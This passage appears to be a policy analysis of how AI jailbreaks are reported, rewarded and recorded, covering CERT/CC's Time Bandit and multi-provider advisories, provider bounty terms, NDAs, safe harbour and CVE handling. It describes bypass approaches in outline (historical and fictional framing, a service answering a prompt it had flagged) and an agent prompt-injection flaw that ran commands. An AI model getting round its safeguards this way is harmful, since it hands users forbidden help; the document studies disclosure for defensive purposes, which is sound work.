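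Finders may give up on longer forms. The forms in the survey ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Finders told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while the people who process reports wanted more detail.

CERT/CC found two routes into the Time Bandit bypass, one that worked without logging in and one that required an account. Several times in a row during the test, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt, saying the prompt violated its usage policies, and then answered it anyway. A tester who stopped reading at the warning would have recorded a refusal. Evidently one safeguard had recognised the prompt, but no other safeguard had stopped the answer.

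Reproducing a bypass can still leave it unclear whether the output is real. In the case with several providers, the example sent to DeepSeek appeared to expose its model's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied on 27 March 2025 that these were hallucinations and that nothing had leaked. A finder can often test an apparent password leaked by an ordinary program, but usually has nothing to compare with a supposed secret from a language model. The provider can look up the real one.

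If a bypass makes an image service produce sexual material involving children, a finder who saves a screenshot for the report may commit a crime by possessing it. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this. FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system they built, has a question about such material at the start and directs the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

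### Telling the other providers

A bypass can work on services that share no code, because their makers trained the models in similar ways. An ordinary bug is usually in one vendor's code, or in code that several vendors copied. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that nearly identical wording worked on all the affected services. One technique worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service, and the other worked on all of these except Meta AI.

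The table shows how long each provider had between CERT/CC's notice and publication.

| Case | Provider | Date of CERT/CC's notice | Publication | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit (VU#733789) | OpenAI | 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 |
| Several providers (VU#667211) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 |
| Several providers (VU#667211) | Meta | 18 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 38 |
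| Several providers (VU#667211) | X | 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 17 |

Publication exposes every provider at once, including those notified last, because anyone who reads about a bypass of one service can try it on the others. A provider that announces a bypass after finishing its own mitigation can therefore endanger its competitors' services. X had about a third as much time before publication as OpenAI had. CERT/CC gives no reason for notifying Meta and X later. It also names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but lists no notice to Microsoft, though Microsoft may have been told another way.

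When providers are notified on different days, any publication date has a drawback. CERT/CC kept to April, which left X less than three weeks to respond. If it had given X a full 45 days, it would have published on 23 May. The other providers' users would have waited four more weeks to hear about the problem, and more people would have known about it for longer while it was still secret.

Often nobody knows at the start which providers to tell. Kuszmar also tried Time Bandit on Google's Gemini, where it worked only to a limited degree, and CERT/CC's notice lists OpenAI as the only vendor. Lauren McIlvenny works at the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon University that runs CERT/CC. She explains in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a finder may spot a problem in one system without checking whether other vendors,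 or the companies that build products on their models, have the same weakness. A finder who does check has more forms to fill in. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. They also argue that the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in many bounty programmes leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company about a bypass that works there too. Anthropic's newer programme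 for cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5 expressly allows this.

CERT/CC shares more freely, and before publication it may inform anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including vendors whose products are unaffected, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure. This helps when a technique might work on almost any service. However, a recipient can use a bypass just by typing it in, so each additional person who knows the wording adds to the risk of a leak.

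### The 45-day deadline

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It may wait longer if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It also negotiates dates with vendors and may decline to publish.

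CERT/CC's pages give slightly different starting points for the disclosure period. Under the policy, the period starts with the initial report, but CERT/CC tells vendors that it starts with the first attempt to contact them. For Time Bandit, the period was exactly 45 days when counted from that first attempt. Kuszmar must have reported it to CERT/CC by 16 December, so the period since his report may have been a little longer. In the case with several providers, CERT/CC published five days after the standard period had ended for those it notified first.

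CERT/CC's 45-day rule is much older than chat services. CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would take effect on 9 October of that year, and people objected immediately. One critic told Government Technology that the delay helped criminals because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC answers that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline would not help. It says it publishes even without a fix because finders who see no responsible route to publication often release the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

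Other organisations set different deadlines. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary software, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw or publish an advisory. Transluce sets a 60-day limit for security vulnerabilities in AI systems and will extend it by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

A chat provider has no patch to distribute, which is a reason for a shorter deadline. But there is disagreement about how long the repair itself should take. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google does not consider disclosure programmes the right answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

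Both could be right, because they may mean different repairs. No deadline will produce a model that resists every bypass. Blocking one reported technique is a smaller job, which Anthropic finished for Fable 5 less than a month after the model's launch. A provider can promise to finish only the smaller job, and 45 or 60 days is a reasonable deadline for it.

### Mitigation without a fixed version

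For curl, everyone can publish when a corrected version is released. Neither the Time Bandit case nor the case with several providers had a fixed version to wait for, so CERT/CC timed its notices by the calendar. In the Time Bandit case, OpenAI told BleepingComputer that it was still improving its defenses against this jailbreak and others but could not commit to a date for fully fixing them. CERT/CC published on day 45 and recorded the bypass as mitigated, although journalists reported getting it to work that same day. In the case with several providers, CERT/CC reported that various vendors had altered their services, without saying which ones.

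A provider also has to decide how broad its fix should be. If it blocks only the exact wording in the report, a slightly different prompt may still work, and retesting the original prompt will wrongly suggest that the problem is gone. Transluce sometimes holds back some of its attack prompts so that it can later test whether the developer has fixed the broader problem or only the examples it received. Researchers similarly test machine-learning models on data not used in training. Holding prompts back does, however, leave the developer with fewer examples to work from.

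### How much to publish

CERT/CC usually shows the vendor and the finder a draft one or two weeks before publication and takes their comments, but it makes the final decision about what appears on its site. When vendors disagree with its assessment, it also posts their statements. People in the field still argue about how much of the bypass technique a public notice should contain.

Publishing full details of a flaw is a well-established practice in software security. It lets outsiders confirm the flaw, check the repair and look for the same weakness elsewhere, and it puts pressure on a vendor that would rather do nothing. Longpre makes the argument about pressure for AI in Stanford HAI's article *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). He recalls that software companies once did not want to hear about security bugs either.

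The argument is weaker for a hosted chat service, whose users have nothing to patch. The exact wording of a bypass is useful for defense mostly to other providers and researchers, and a coordinator can send it to them privately. Attackers need very little skill to copy a prompt. CSET says that machine-learning flaws in general are often hard to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit. Publication is riskier still for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Transluce says it may keep dangerous details private for these models.

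One compromise is to publish the general class of a bypass and its effects but withhold the working prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this, with an NDA that could still cover full prompts and harmful answers but would let a finder describe the work at a high level once the provider had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. CERT/CC's notice on Time Bandit also omits prompts, though it explains the approach in some detail. The weakness of this compromise is that a description precise enough for others to check may also show a skilled reader what to try.

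Some providers want nothing published without their consent. Anthropic's bounty terms for weapons-related bypasses, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Keeping a bypass secret until it is mitigated is easy to defend, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting a powerful one openly is dangerous. After mitigation, secrecy mainly keeps the public and other providers from learning how often safeguards fail. A rule of silence until mitigation also needs a deadline, because otherwise a provider that cannot say when it will finish could postpone publication forever.

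Some finders announce a bypass but keep the technique to themselves. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous finder known for posting jailbreaks online, claimed in July 2026 to have a universal bypass but withheld it. Attackers can't copy a technique from such an announcement, but outsiders can't measure how often it works or on how many subjects, so the claim remains unverified. A coordinator can reproduce a bypass privately and then confirm publicly that it works, as CERT/CC did for Time Bandit.

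### Legal safe harbour

Finders take a personal risk at every step because usage policies like OpenAI's make no exception for good intentions. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Advocates usually want it to cover both lawsuits and account bans, since a banned researcher can't continue the work or check whether a mitigation holds.

HackerOne, the company that passed the curl report to curl's developers, has campaigned for such protection. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that providers' terms often forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that broad readings of these terms can deter researchers from looking for serious flaws. HackerOne supports an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and has urged the US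 Department of Justice to extend its protection for good-faith security research to AI research.

Providers have reason to hesitate because a researcher probing a safeguard against biological weapons may send the same messages as someone who wants a weapon, and an attacker who is caught could claim good faith. Rules of conduct reduce this problem but don't remove it. A provider can require testers to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report what they find, but it learns whether they complied only after they have obtained the answers.

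Under its disclosure policy, Transluce may refuse advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to adopt such a policy, but it also puts the public at risk if a serious bypass is published before the developer can block it. Researchers' legal position remains unsettled. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because many standard security channels exclude them.

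### What became of the reform proposals

The most influential plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel and others, 2025), came out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. According to Stanford HAI, it called for safe harbours, a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports of flaws to every affected developer and track the response.

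The researchers released the form, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026 after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations. It requires six answers, with up to 30 fields for those who want to give more, and produces a report that other software can read. The finder can download the report and deliver it personally, or choose recipients from a list. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, which matters because a central store of working bypasses would attract attackers.

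The coordination centre exists only in part. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, where staff from CERT/CC and a related AI security team can review a report and contact the affected companies. But Zhu and colleagues described the launch version as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to go further by grading each bypass and publishing statistics on how long repairs take. It would also notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a temporary embargo, so X would not have faced its 17-day deadline.

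The British proposal concentrates on the programmes that providers run themselves. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the NCSC, adapts software disclosure to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that it covers both bounty and disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses and draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its main recommendations are that providers define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers.

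The institute and the NCSC warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They did not settle how to handle attacks that transfer between models or how public a programme should be. Their advice has had limited visible effect. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

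The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI models. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it, and Transluce wrote its August 2026 policy to meet this requirement. The policy allows Transluce to tell other developers about a vulnerability that may transfer to their systems. It also contains an exception for binding agreements, since an evaluator may have to sign an NDA to get privileged access to a model. In those cases Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the contract allows, so a provider can still restrict what an independent evaluator tells the public or other companies.

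## What providers' reporting programmes accept and exclude

Most finders have no contract with a provider, so the public terms of the provider's reporting programmes determine where they can send a bypass, whether they get paid and what they may publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. These bounties exclude text-only bypasses, which produce a forbidden answer but have no other effect on the service. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate programmes for a few kinds of bypass, mainly universal ones that extract information about biological threats.

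### Security bounties

OpenAI's security bounty offers the largest sums. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's terms on Bugcrowd excludes the content of a model's answers unless they also have a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the bounty covers. OpenAI listed persuading the model to write malicious code as an example of what it would not pay for, and asked finders to report model behaviour through a feedback form instead.

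Anthropic runs its public security bounty through HackerOne. The May 2026 policy requires a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited. The policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic invites reports of these by email if they are detailed enough to replicate. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different email address for the same kind of report. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form for universal bypasses concerning biological threats, which people outside its bounties can use. Finders have to work out which route applies before they submit a report.

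Google launched a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to its *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum reward at $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty. Jailbreaks do not qualify, and Google asks people to report them through the feedback tools inside its products.

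Microsoft's bounty terms typically offer no reward for a prompt attack that affects only the attacker, and most text-only bypasses are of this kind. Finders may be able to sell their reports to 0DIN instead, a programme run by Firefox's developer, Mozilla, that buys reports of bypasses in other companies' models.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful flaws that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers, for example, prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent (a model that can operate a browser or other software for its user). These attacks must work at least 50% of the time. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary of a press report, puts the maximum reward at $7,500.

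OpenAI also puts jailbreaks out of scope, but it may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and discrete steps would remedy it. It rules out general bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as making the model use rude language or repeat something easy to find with a search engine. A finder who can demonstrate serious harm can therefore argue for payment, but OpenAI does not guarantee it.

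Under these rules, a reward can depend on how the finder obtained a forbidden answer. OpenAI accepts reports about evading account restrictions or manipulating the signals it uses to decide how far to trust an account. Someone who made a higher-risk account look trustworthy and so got a forbidden answer from GPT-6 Astra might therefore earn a reward, while someone who got the same answer by rewording the question usually would not. The bounty seems to depend less on what the attacker obtains than on whether the flaw is in ordinary software, such as account controls, that engineers can inspect and repair.

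### Bounties for universal bypasses

OpenAI does pay for universal bypasses in biology. In July, it announced that this bounty would become an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them.

In the preceding round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a finder had to produce a single prompt that obtained answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. The round covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

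Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal bypass of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen content according to a written list of principles. The maximum was $15,000 when Anthropic first expanded its bounty beyond released models, and $25,000 in the round announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants now get free access to a model with the latest classifiers and try to make it answer a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy using its own rubric and pays on a sliding scale.

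Anthropic's newest programme accepts reports of bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Quartz (2026) reported the plan on 1 July, as the model returned to service after being taken offline over a bypass report. The programme is on HackerOne, but Anthropic's announcement did not specify payments, a standard of proof or a publication rule. The classifiers target activities such as writing ransomware and developing exploits. They do not cover scams that involve no malware or hacking, so someone who finds a fraud bypass can only report it to the general email addresses.

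The table compares the programmes of the three providers.

| Programme | Is a text-only bypass in scope? | Proof required | Maximum payment | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | No; use the model feedback form | Demonstrated security impact | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | After authorisation, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Plausible, material harm for most agent flaws; 50% success for prompt injection | $7,500 | Not stated in the announcement |
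| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Only universal biology bypasses | Success on OpenAI's set biology challenge | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic security bounty | No; use email | Working proof of concept | No general scale in the policy | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic model-safety bounty | Only universal biology bypasses | Detailed answers to Anthropic's questions | $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
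| Anthropic Fable 5 programme | Cybersecurity bypasses | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Google AI rewards | No; use in-product feedback | Enough detail to reproduce | $30,000 with bonuses | Yes, after giving Google time to fix the flaw |

### Why providers exclude most bypasses

OpenAI said on Bugcrowd that it excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. OpenAI's feedback form sends reports of these issues to researchers who can use them to improve the model. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying, similarly, that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

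*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) had earlier given more detailed reasons for Google's exclusion. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so blocking them all may be impossible. Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.

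Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw is easier in conventional software. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause, and a programmer can often trace them to the same piece of code. Nobody can reliably do this for two prompts that get past a model's refusal training. If a provider treated every new wording as a new flaw, a finder could submit a hundred variants of one prompt and claim a reward for each, but a provider that merged reports too freely would refuse to pay for new techniques.

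Reported bypasses can also be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox explain that when a reported prompt fails, Google's staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs once in a hundred attempts. In the last case, if attempts are independent, staff would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Requiring a minimum success rate reduces the number of attempts needed. At the 50% that OpenAI requires for prompt injections, five attempts give a 97% chance. But a minimum also excludes less reliable bypasses, which an attacker can still use by trying repeatedly.

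The biology bounties show that providers can manage most of these problems. The provider chooses the questions in advance, so it decides which answers matter and gives every finder the same test. Requiring a universal bypass reduces the number of valid reports. In its GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI also avoided the problem of duplicates by promising the full reward only to the first finder to succeed. The objections to an open offer to buy every bypass are therefore strong, but they apply much less to a bounty with a defined target. Someone still has to write the questions, vet the participants and grade the answers, and that work is easier to justify for biological weapons than for rude language.

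Providers also have a reason to focus on universal bypasses. Anthropic notes in its discussion of cybersecurity that causing harm may require several steps, and that a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them. But a narrow bypass could still give an attacker the one step they were missing. Such a bypass might earn a small discretionary award from OpenAI, but it would not meet Anthropic's definition of a universal bypass.

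### What "out of scope" means

Calling a bypass out of scope determines how a provider handles the report and does not show that the bypass is harmless. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from two bounties but offers $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak in a third, which is more than the usual maximum for a critical flaw in ChatGPT. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes content issues along with denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable, and break-ins at its premises. Some of these could do great damage. Brown and Jaycox defend the exclusion of jailbreaks but acknowledge in the same article that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

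A few exclusions do depend on low harm, such as OpenAI's examples of rude language and easily found information. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which governed AI reports before the dedicated programme, similarly excluded harmful answers that were already available online. Checking online availability is a simple test of uplift. A rejection on that ground is some evidence that a bypass matters little, but a rejection under a blanket rule against jailbreaks is not, because the provider may never have assessed the answer. Anyone who cites a rejection therefore needs to know which rule the provider applied.

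### What exclusion does to finders' incentives

People who make a living from bounties have little reason to look for bypasses that nobody pays for. A month spent on ChatGPT's ordinary code might produce a critical flaw worth $30,000, but OpenAI would probably pay nothing for fraud bypasses found in the same time. The providers' bypass bounties concentrate on biology, so skilled outsiders are likely to test other subjects less thoroughly.

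Excluding jailbreaks from a bounty also weakens the provider's influence over their publication. Google pays only if the finder gives it time to fix the flaw before disclosing it. Someone who finds an excluded jailbreak loses no reward by publishing it immediately, and may doubt that the bounty's confidentiality rules apply to a report it does not accept. The finder could also sell the jailbreak to 0DIN or to criminals.

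The strength of these effects is hard to judge because money is not the only motive. David Kuszmar spent weeks trying to report the Time Bandit bypass when OpenAI's bounty excluded jailbreaks, and some finders publish bypasses for the reputation. A feedback form can also work well if someone reads it and replies, but the providers' terms promise little to people who use the feedback routes. Anthropic commits to acknowledging security bounty reports within three business days, but makes no such specific commitment for jailbreaks sent by email.

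Paying for every bypass would also create bad incentives, because finders would look for whatever was easiest to produce and could use a language model to generate variants in bulk. Anthropic already reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. Google's early experience is only a partial guide to the likely workload because jailbreaks were out of scope. In about a year, Google received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products, and roughly one in six led to a mitigation, similar to the rate in its wider reward programme. An open offer to pay for jailbreaks might have attracted many more reports of lower quality.

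Research grants can fund this work without paying per bypass. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, and to use the results to work out how to classify their impact and identify duplicates. A grant gives its recipient no reason to submit trivial variants, but it does little for someone unknown to the provider who has already found a serious bypass.

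### What a payment shows

A payment shows that a bypass met the programme's criteria, which may differ from what matters to an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first finder to get answers to all ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. An attacker would have all ten answers either way. OpenAI offered more for the single prompt because it was looking for universal bypasses, so the difference in reward does not measure a difference in harm.

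Because OpenAI also requires a bypass to avoid moderation, a submission can fail the test for the full reward and still describe a working bypass. A biology bypass that behaved like Time Bandit, where ChatGPT removed the prompt and then answered it anyway, would apparently fail even though the user would have the answer. The requirement makes sense if OpenAI wants to find bypasses that its monitoring misses.

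A payment also does not establish that the answers would help someone make a weapon, that the bypass works on the provider's other products, or that it still works. Failing to win a reward is weak evidence against a finding, since someone else may have reported it first.

### What confidentiality keeps from the public

Bounties that let finders publish generally exclude bypasses, and the biology bounties that do pay for them restrict what finders can publish. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's attitude to disclosure as "we buy bugs, not silence", but Google does not buy jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. Participants in Anthropic's model-safety bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to discuss the bypasses they found, the test questions or the classifiers.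 Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A working biology bypass could help someone cause mass casualties, and publishing the questions would spoil the test and show which details the provider considers most dangerous. But a provider could publish how many universal bypasses its bounty had found, and how long each took to block, without revealing any technique. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a bounty has paid out often or never, and they can infer little from participants' silence because an NDA requires it in both cases.

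Confidentiality rules can also prevent researchers from warning other providers. Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. Its published terms for the model-safety bounty do not include this promise. On a plain reading, those terms require a participant who discovers that a bypass of Claude's biology safeguards also works on ChatGPT to get Anthropic's permission before telling OpenAI.

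## How advisories and databases record a bypass

Because most bounty findings are confidential, outsiders learn about individual bypasses from news reports, finders' own posts, and a small number of advisories and database entries. The fields in these records suit ordinary software better than a chat service. The poor fit is clear in two CERT/CC notices, VU#733789 on Time Bandit and VU#667211 on the two bypasses that worked on several providers' services.

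### The two notices, field by field

Each notice begins with prose fields for the overview, description, impact and solution. CERT/CC then lists vendors, with each vendor's status and any statement from it. Dates and a revision number follow the vendor list.

| Field | VU#733789 | VU#667211 |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | One bypass of ChatGPT-4o, by historical framing | Two bypasses of several services, by fictional framing and by asking how not to answer |
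| Description | Two routes into the bypass, both reproduced by CERT/CC | The services that each bypass affects |
| Impact | Instructions for weapons or drugs; phishing emails and malware at scale | Similar harms, but "low severity" for each bypass on its own |
| Solution | OpenAI has mitigated the flaw | Various vendors have sent statements and altered their services |
| Vendor status | OpenAI: Unknown | DeepSeek: Not Affected by the first bypass, Unknown for the second; six other providers: Unknown |
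| Vendor statement | None received | DeepSeek's only |
| Latest revision | 27 July 2026 | 29 April 2025 |
| CVE identifier | None | None |

CERT/CC numbers the flaws within each notice, but it doesn't count them the same way each time. In VU#733789, the two numbers refer to two routes into the same bypass, one through ordinary conversation and one through ChatGPT's search function. In VU#667211, they refer to two separate techniques. David Kuszmar also reported the fictional framing, and Jacob Liddle reported the other technique.

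In the overview of VU#667211, CERT/CC concludes that the two bypasses indicate "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". It bases this on the nearly identical wording that worked on each service, but the advisory's description calls the wording exactly the same. This small difference matters because a tester who has to adjust the wording for each service is not running quite the same test.

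Both impact fields describe what an attacker could do but give no example of anyone doing it. Besides harmful answers, both list the use of a well-known service as a proxy to hide malicious activity. This resembles a concern in network security, where criminals route attacks through reputable servers to make the traffic look less suspicious.

### Where the fields disagree

The description in VU#667211 lists DeepSeek among the services that both bypasses affect, but further down, DeepSeek's status for the first bypass is "Not Affected". In a statement beside that status, DeepSeek accepts that the example was "a traditional jailbreak attack", denies that it was an architectural vulnerability, and promises to keep improving the model's protection.

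The status and the description can both be correct if they address different issues. CERT/CC's description is about whether the bypass made DeepSeek's service break its rules. DeepSeek's reply is about whether the service leaked its real system prompt and internal parameters, and whether such a notice should cover jailbreaks. A single status field cannot record both, so someone who read only the status would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek's service had resisted the bypass.

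The CERT/CC notice lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X with the status "Unknown" and no statement. The only statement in the notice comes from DeepSeek, the one company listed as "Not Affected". Yet according to the solution field, various affected vendors have provided statements and altered their services. Other providers may have replied privately or through a channel that does not feed the statement field, but CERT/CC does not explain this discrepancy in the notice.

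The status "Unknown" also covers different situations. Meta's status is "Unknown" for both bypasses, although CERT/CC lists its service as affected by only the first. Microsoft has no vendor entry, although the description mentions Copilot, so the advisory has no place to record a reply from Microsoft or a change to the service. Both lists of affected services indent Copilot under Claude, as if it were an Anthropic product, probably because of a formatting error.

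VU#733789 covers only one vendor but contains the same kind of conflict. CERT/CC records the flaw as mitigated but gives OpenAI's status as "Unknown" for both routes. It quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in the solution field but records in the statement field that it has received no statement. The spokesperson thanks the finder and describes OpenAI's continuing work against jailbreaks in general, but does not mention Time Bandit or a mitigation. The claim that OpenAI mitigated the flaw therefore rests on CERT/CC's own sentence.

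CERT/CC probably lists the status as "unknown" because the field records only what a vendor has formally told it about the vendor's own products. The word cannot mean that nobody had checked, because CERT/CC had reproduced the bypass itself. The CVE Program uses "unknown" for a product that may be affected, and its rules ask numbering authorities to settle the question within a reasonable time. The rules allow a permanent "unknown" in some cases, such as when nobody has investigated a suspected product. They do not govern CERT/CC's notices, and readers who apply the CVE meaning there will misread them.

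### What the machine-readable versions contain

CERT/CC also publishes its notices in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format that lets a company's software compare an advisory with a list of the products the company uses. The CSAF version of VU#733789 includes the notice's full text, but its product list is empty. The title and text name ChatGPT-4o, but software that checks only the product list won't find it.

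CERT/CC warns in the CSAF file that the notice is "a limited advisory" that mainly identifies vendors, not specific products, and supports only two statuses, known to be affected and known not to be affected. CSAF has other categories, including one for fixed products, but CERT/CC does not use them here. A vendor with the status "Unknown" is apparently left out of the file. OpenAI was the only vendor in this notice.

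CERT/CC's file for VU#667211 omits the six providers listed as "Unknown", so its product list has a single entry, "DeepSeek Products", which it marks as not affected by the first bypass. A company that uses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would find no match if it checked its inventory against this list. DeepSeek's statement is also in the file, but as free text that an inventory check would normally ignore. The file describes the second bypass as working through "prompt injection", a term that does not appear in the web version and does not fit an attack by the user.

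The revision histories also record little. CERT/CC first released VU#733789 on the afternoon of 30 January 2025 and had reached revision 4 by that evening. It released a fifth revision on 27 July 2026 without giving a reason. The only entry in the file's revision history records that release and its date, and the overview, description, impact and solution match the January 2025 text word for word. Nothing in the file shows that anybody retested the bypass in 2026, though a reader could easily assume so from the date.

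### CVE identifiers for hosted services

Neither notice has a CVE identifier. Their web pages show none, and the only identifiers in the machine-readable files are CERT/CC's own VU numbers. CERT/CC does not explain why. One possible reason is that the CVE Program had no settled position on hosted services for years.

That began to change in 2017. In *CVE for hosted services*, MITRE, the American nonprofit that acts as the program's secretariat, wrote that the CVE team had discussed flaws in hosted services several times without deciding what to do. After a board call on 22 February that year, the team concluded that such flaws should receive identifiers, partly because companies were offering more and more software this way. MITRE added that some decisions remained open.

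By the time of the two CERT/CC notices, the CVE rules no longer distinguished between kinds of technology. Version 4.0 dates from May 2024, and We Speak CVE, the program's podcast, described assignment under it as technology neutral, with cloud services and AI as examples. So the fact that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers was not enough reason to refuse Time Bandit an identifier in January 2025.

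The current rules also accommodate services without version numbers. A CVE record must name at least one product that is affected or may be, but the numbering authority can identify it by dates instead of versions. If every known product in the record exists only as a hosted service, the authority must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which makes clear that customers have nothing to install. CERT/CC's file on VU#667211 lists only unaffected products, so copying its product list straight into a CVE record would break the rules.

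Amazon used dates in this way in November 2026 for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted programming environment. The flaw could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's environment through crafted content that an AI agent repeated. In the record, which Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces, Amazon gives the affected period as 18 May to 30 October 2026 and tells customers that they don't need to take any action. The record lacks the hosted-service tag, although Kiro Web appears to qualify for it. A record of Time Bandit could also have used start and end dates if OpenAI had been willing to supply them.

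### Model behaviour and the number of identifiers

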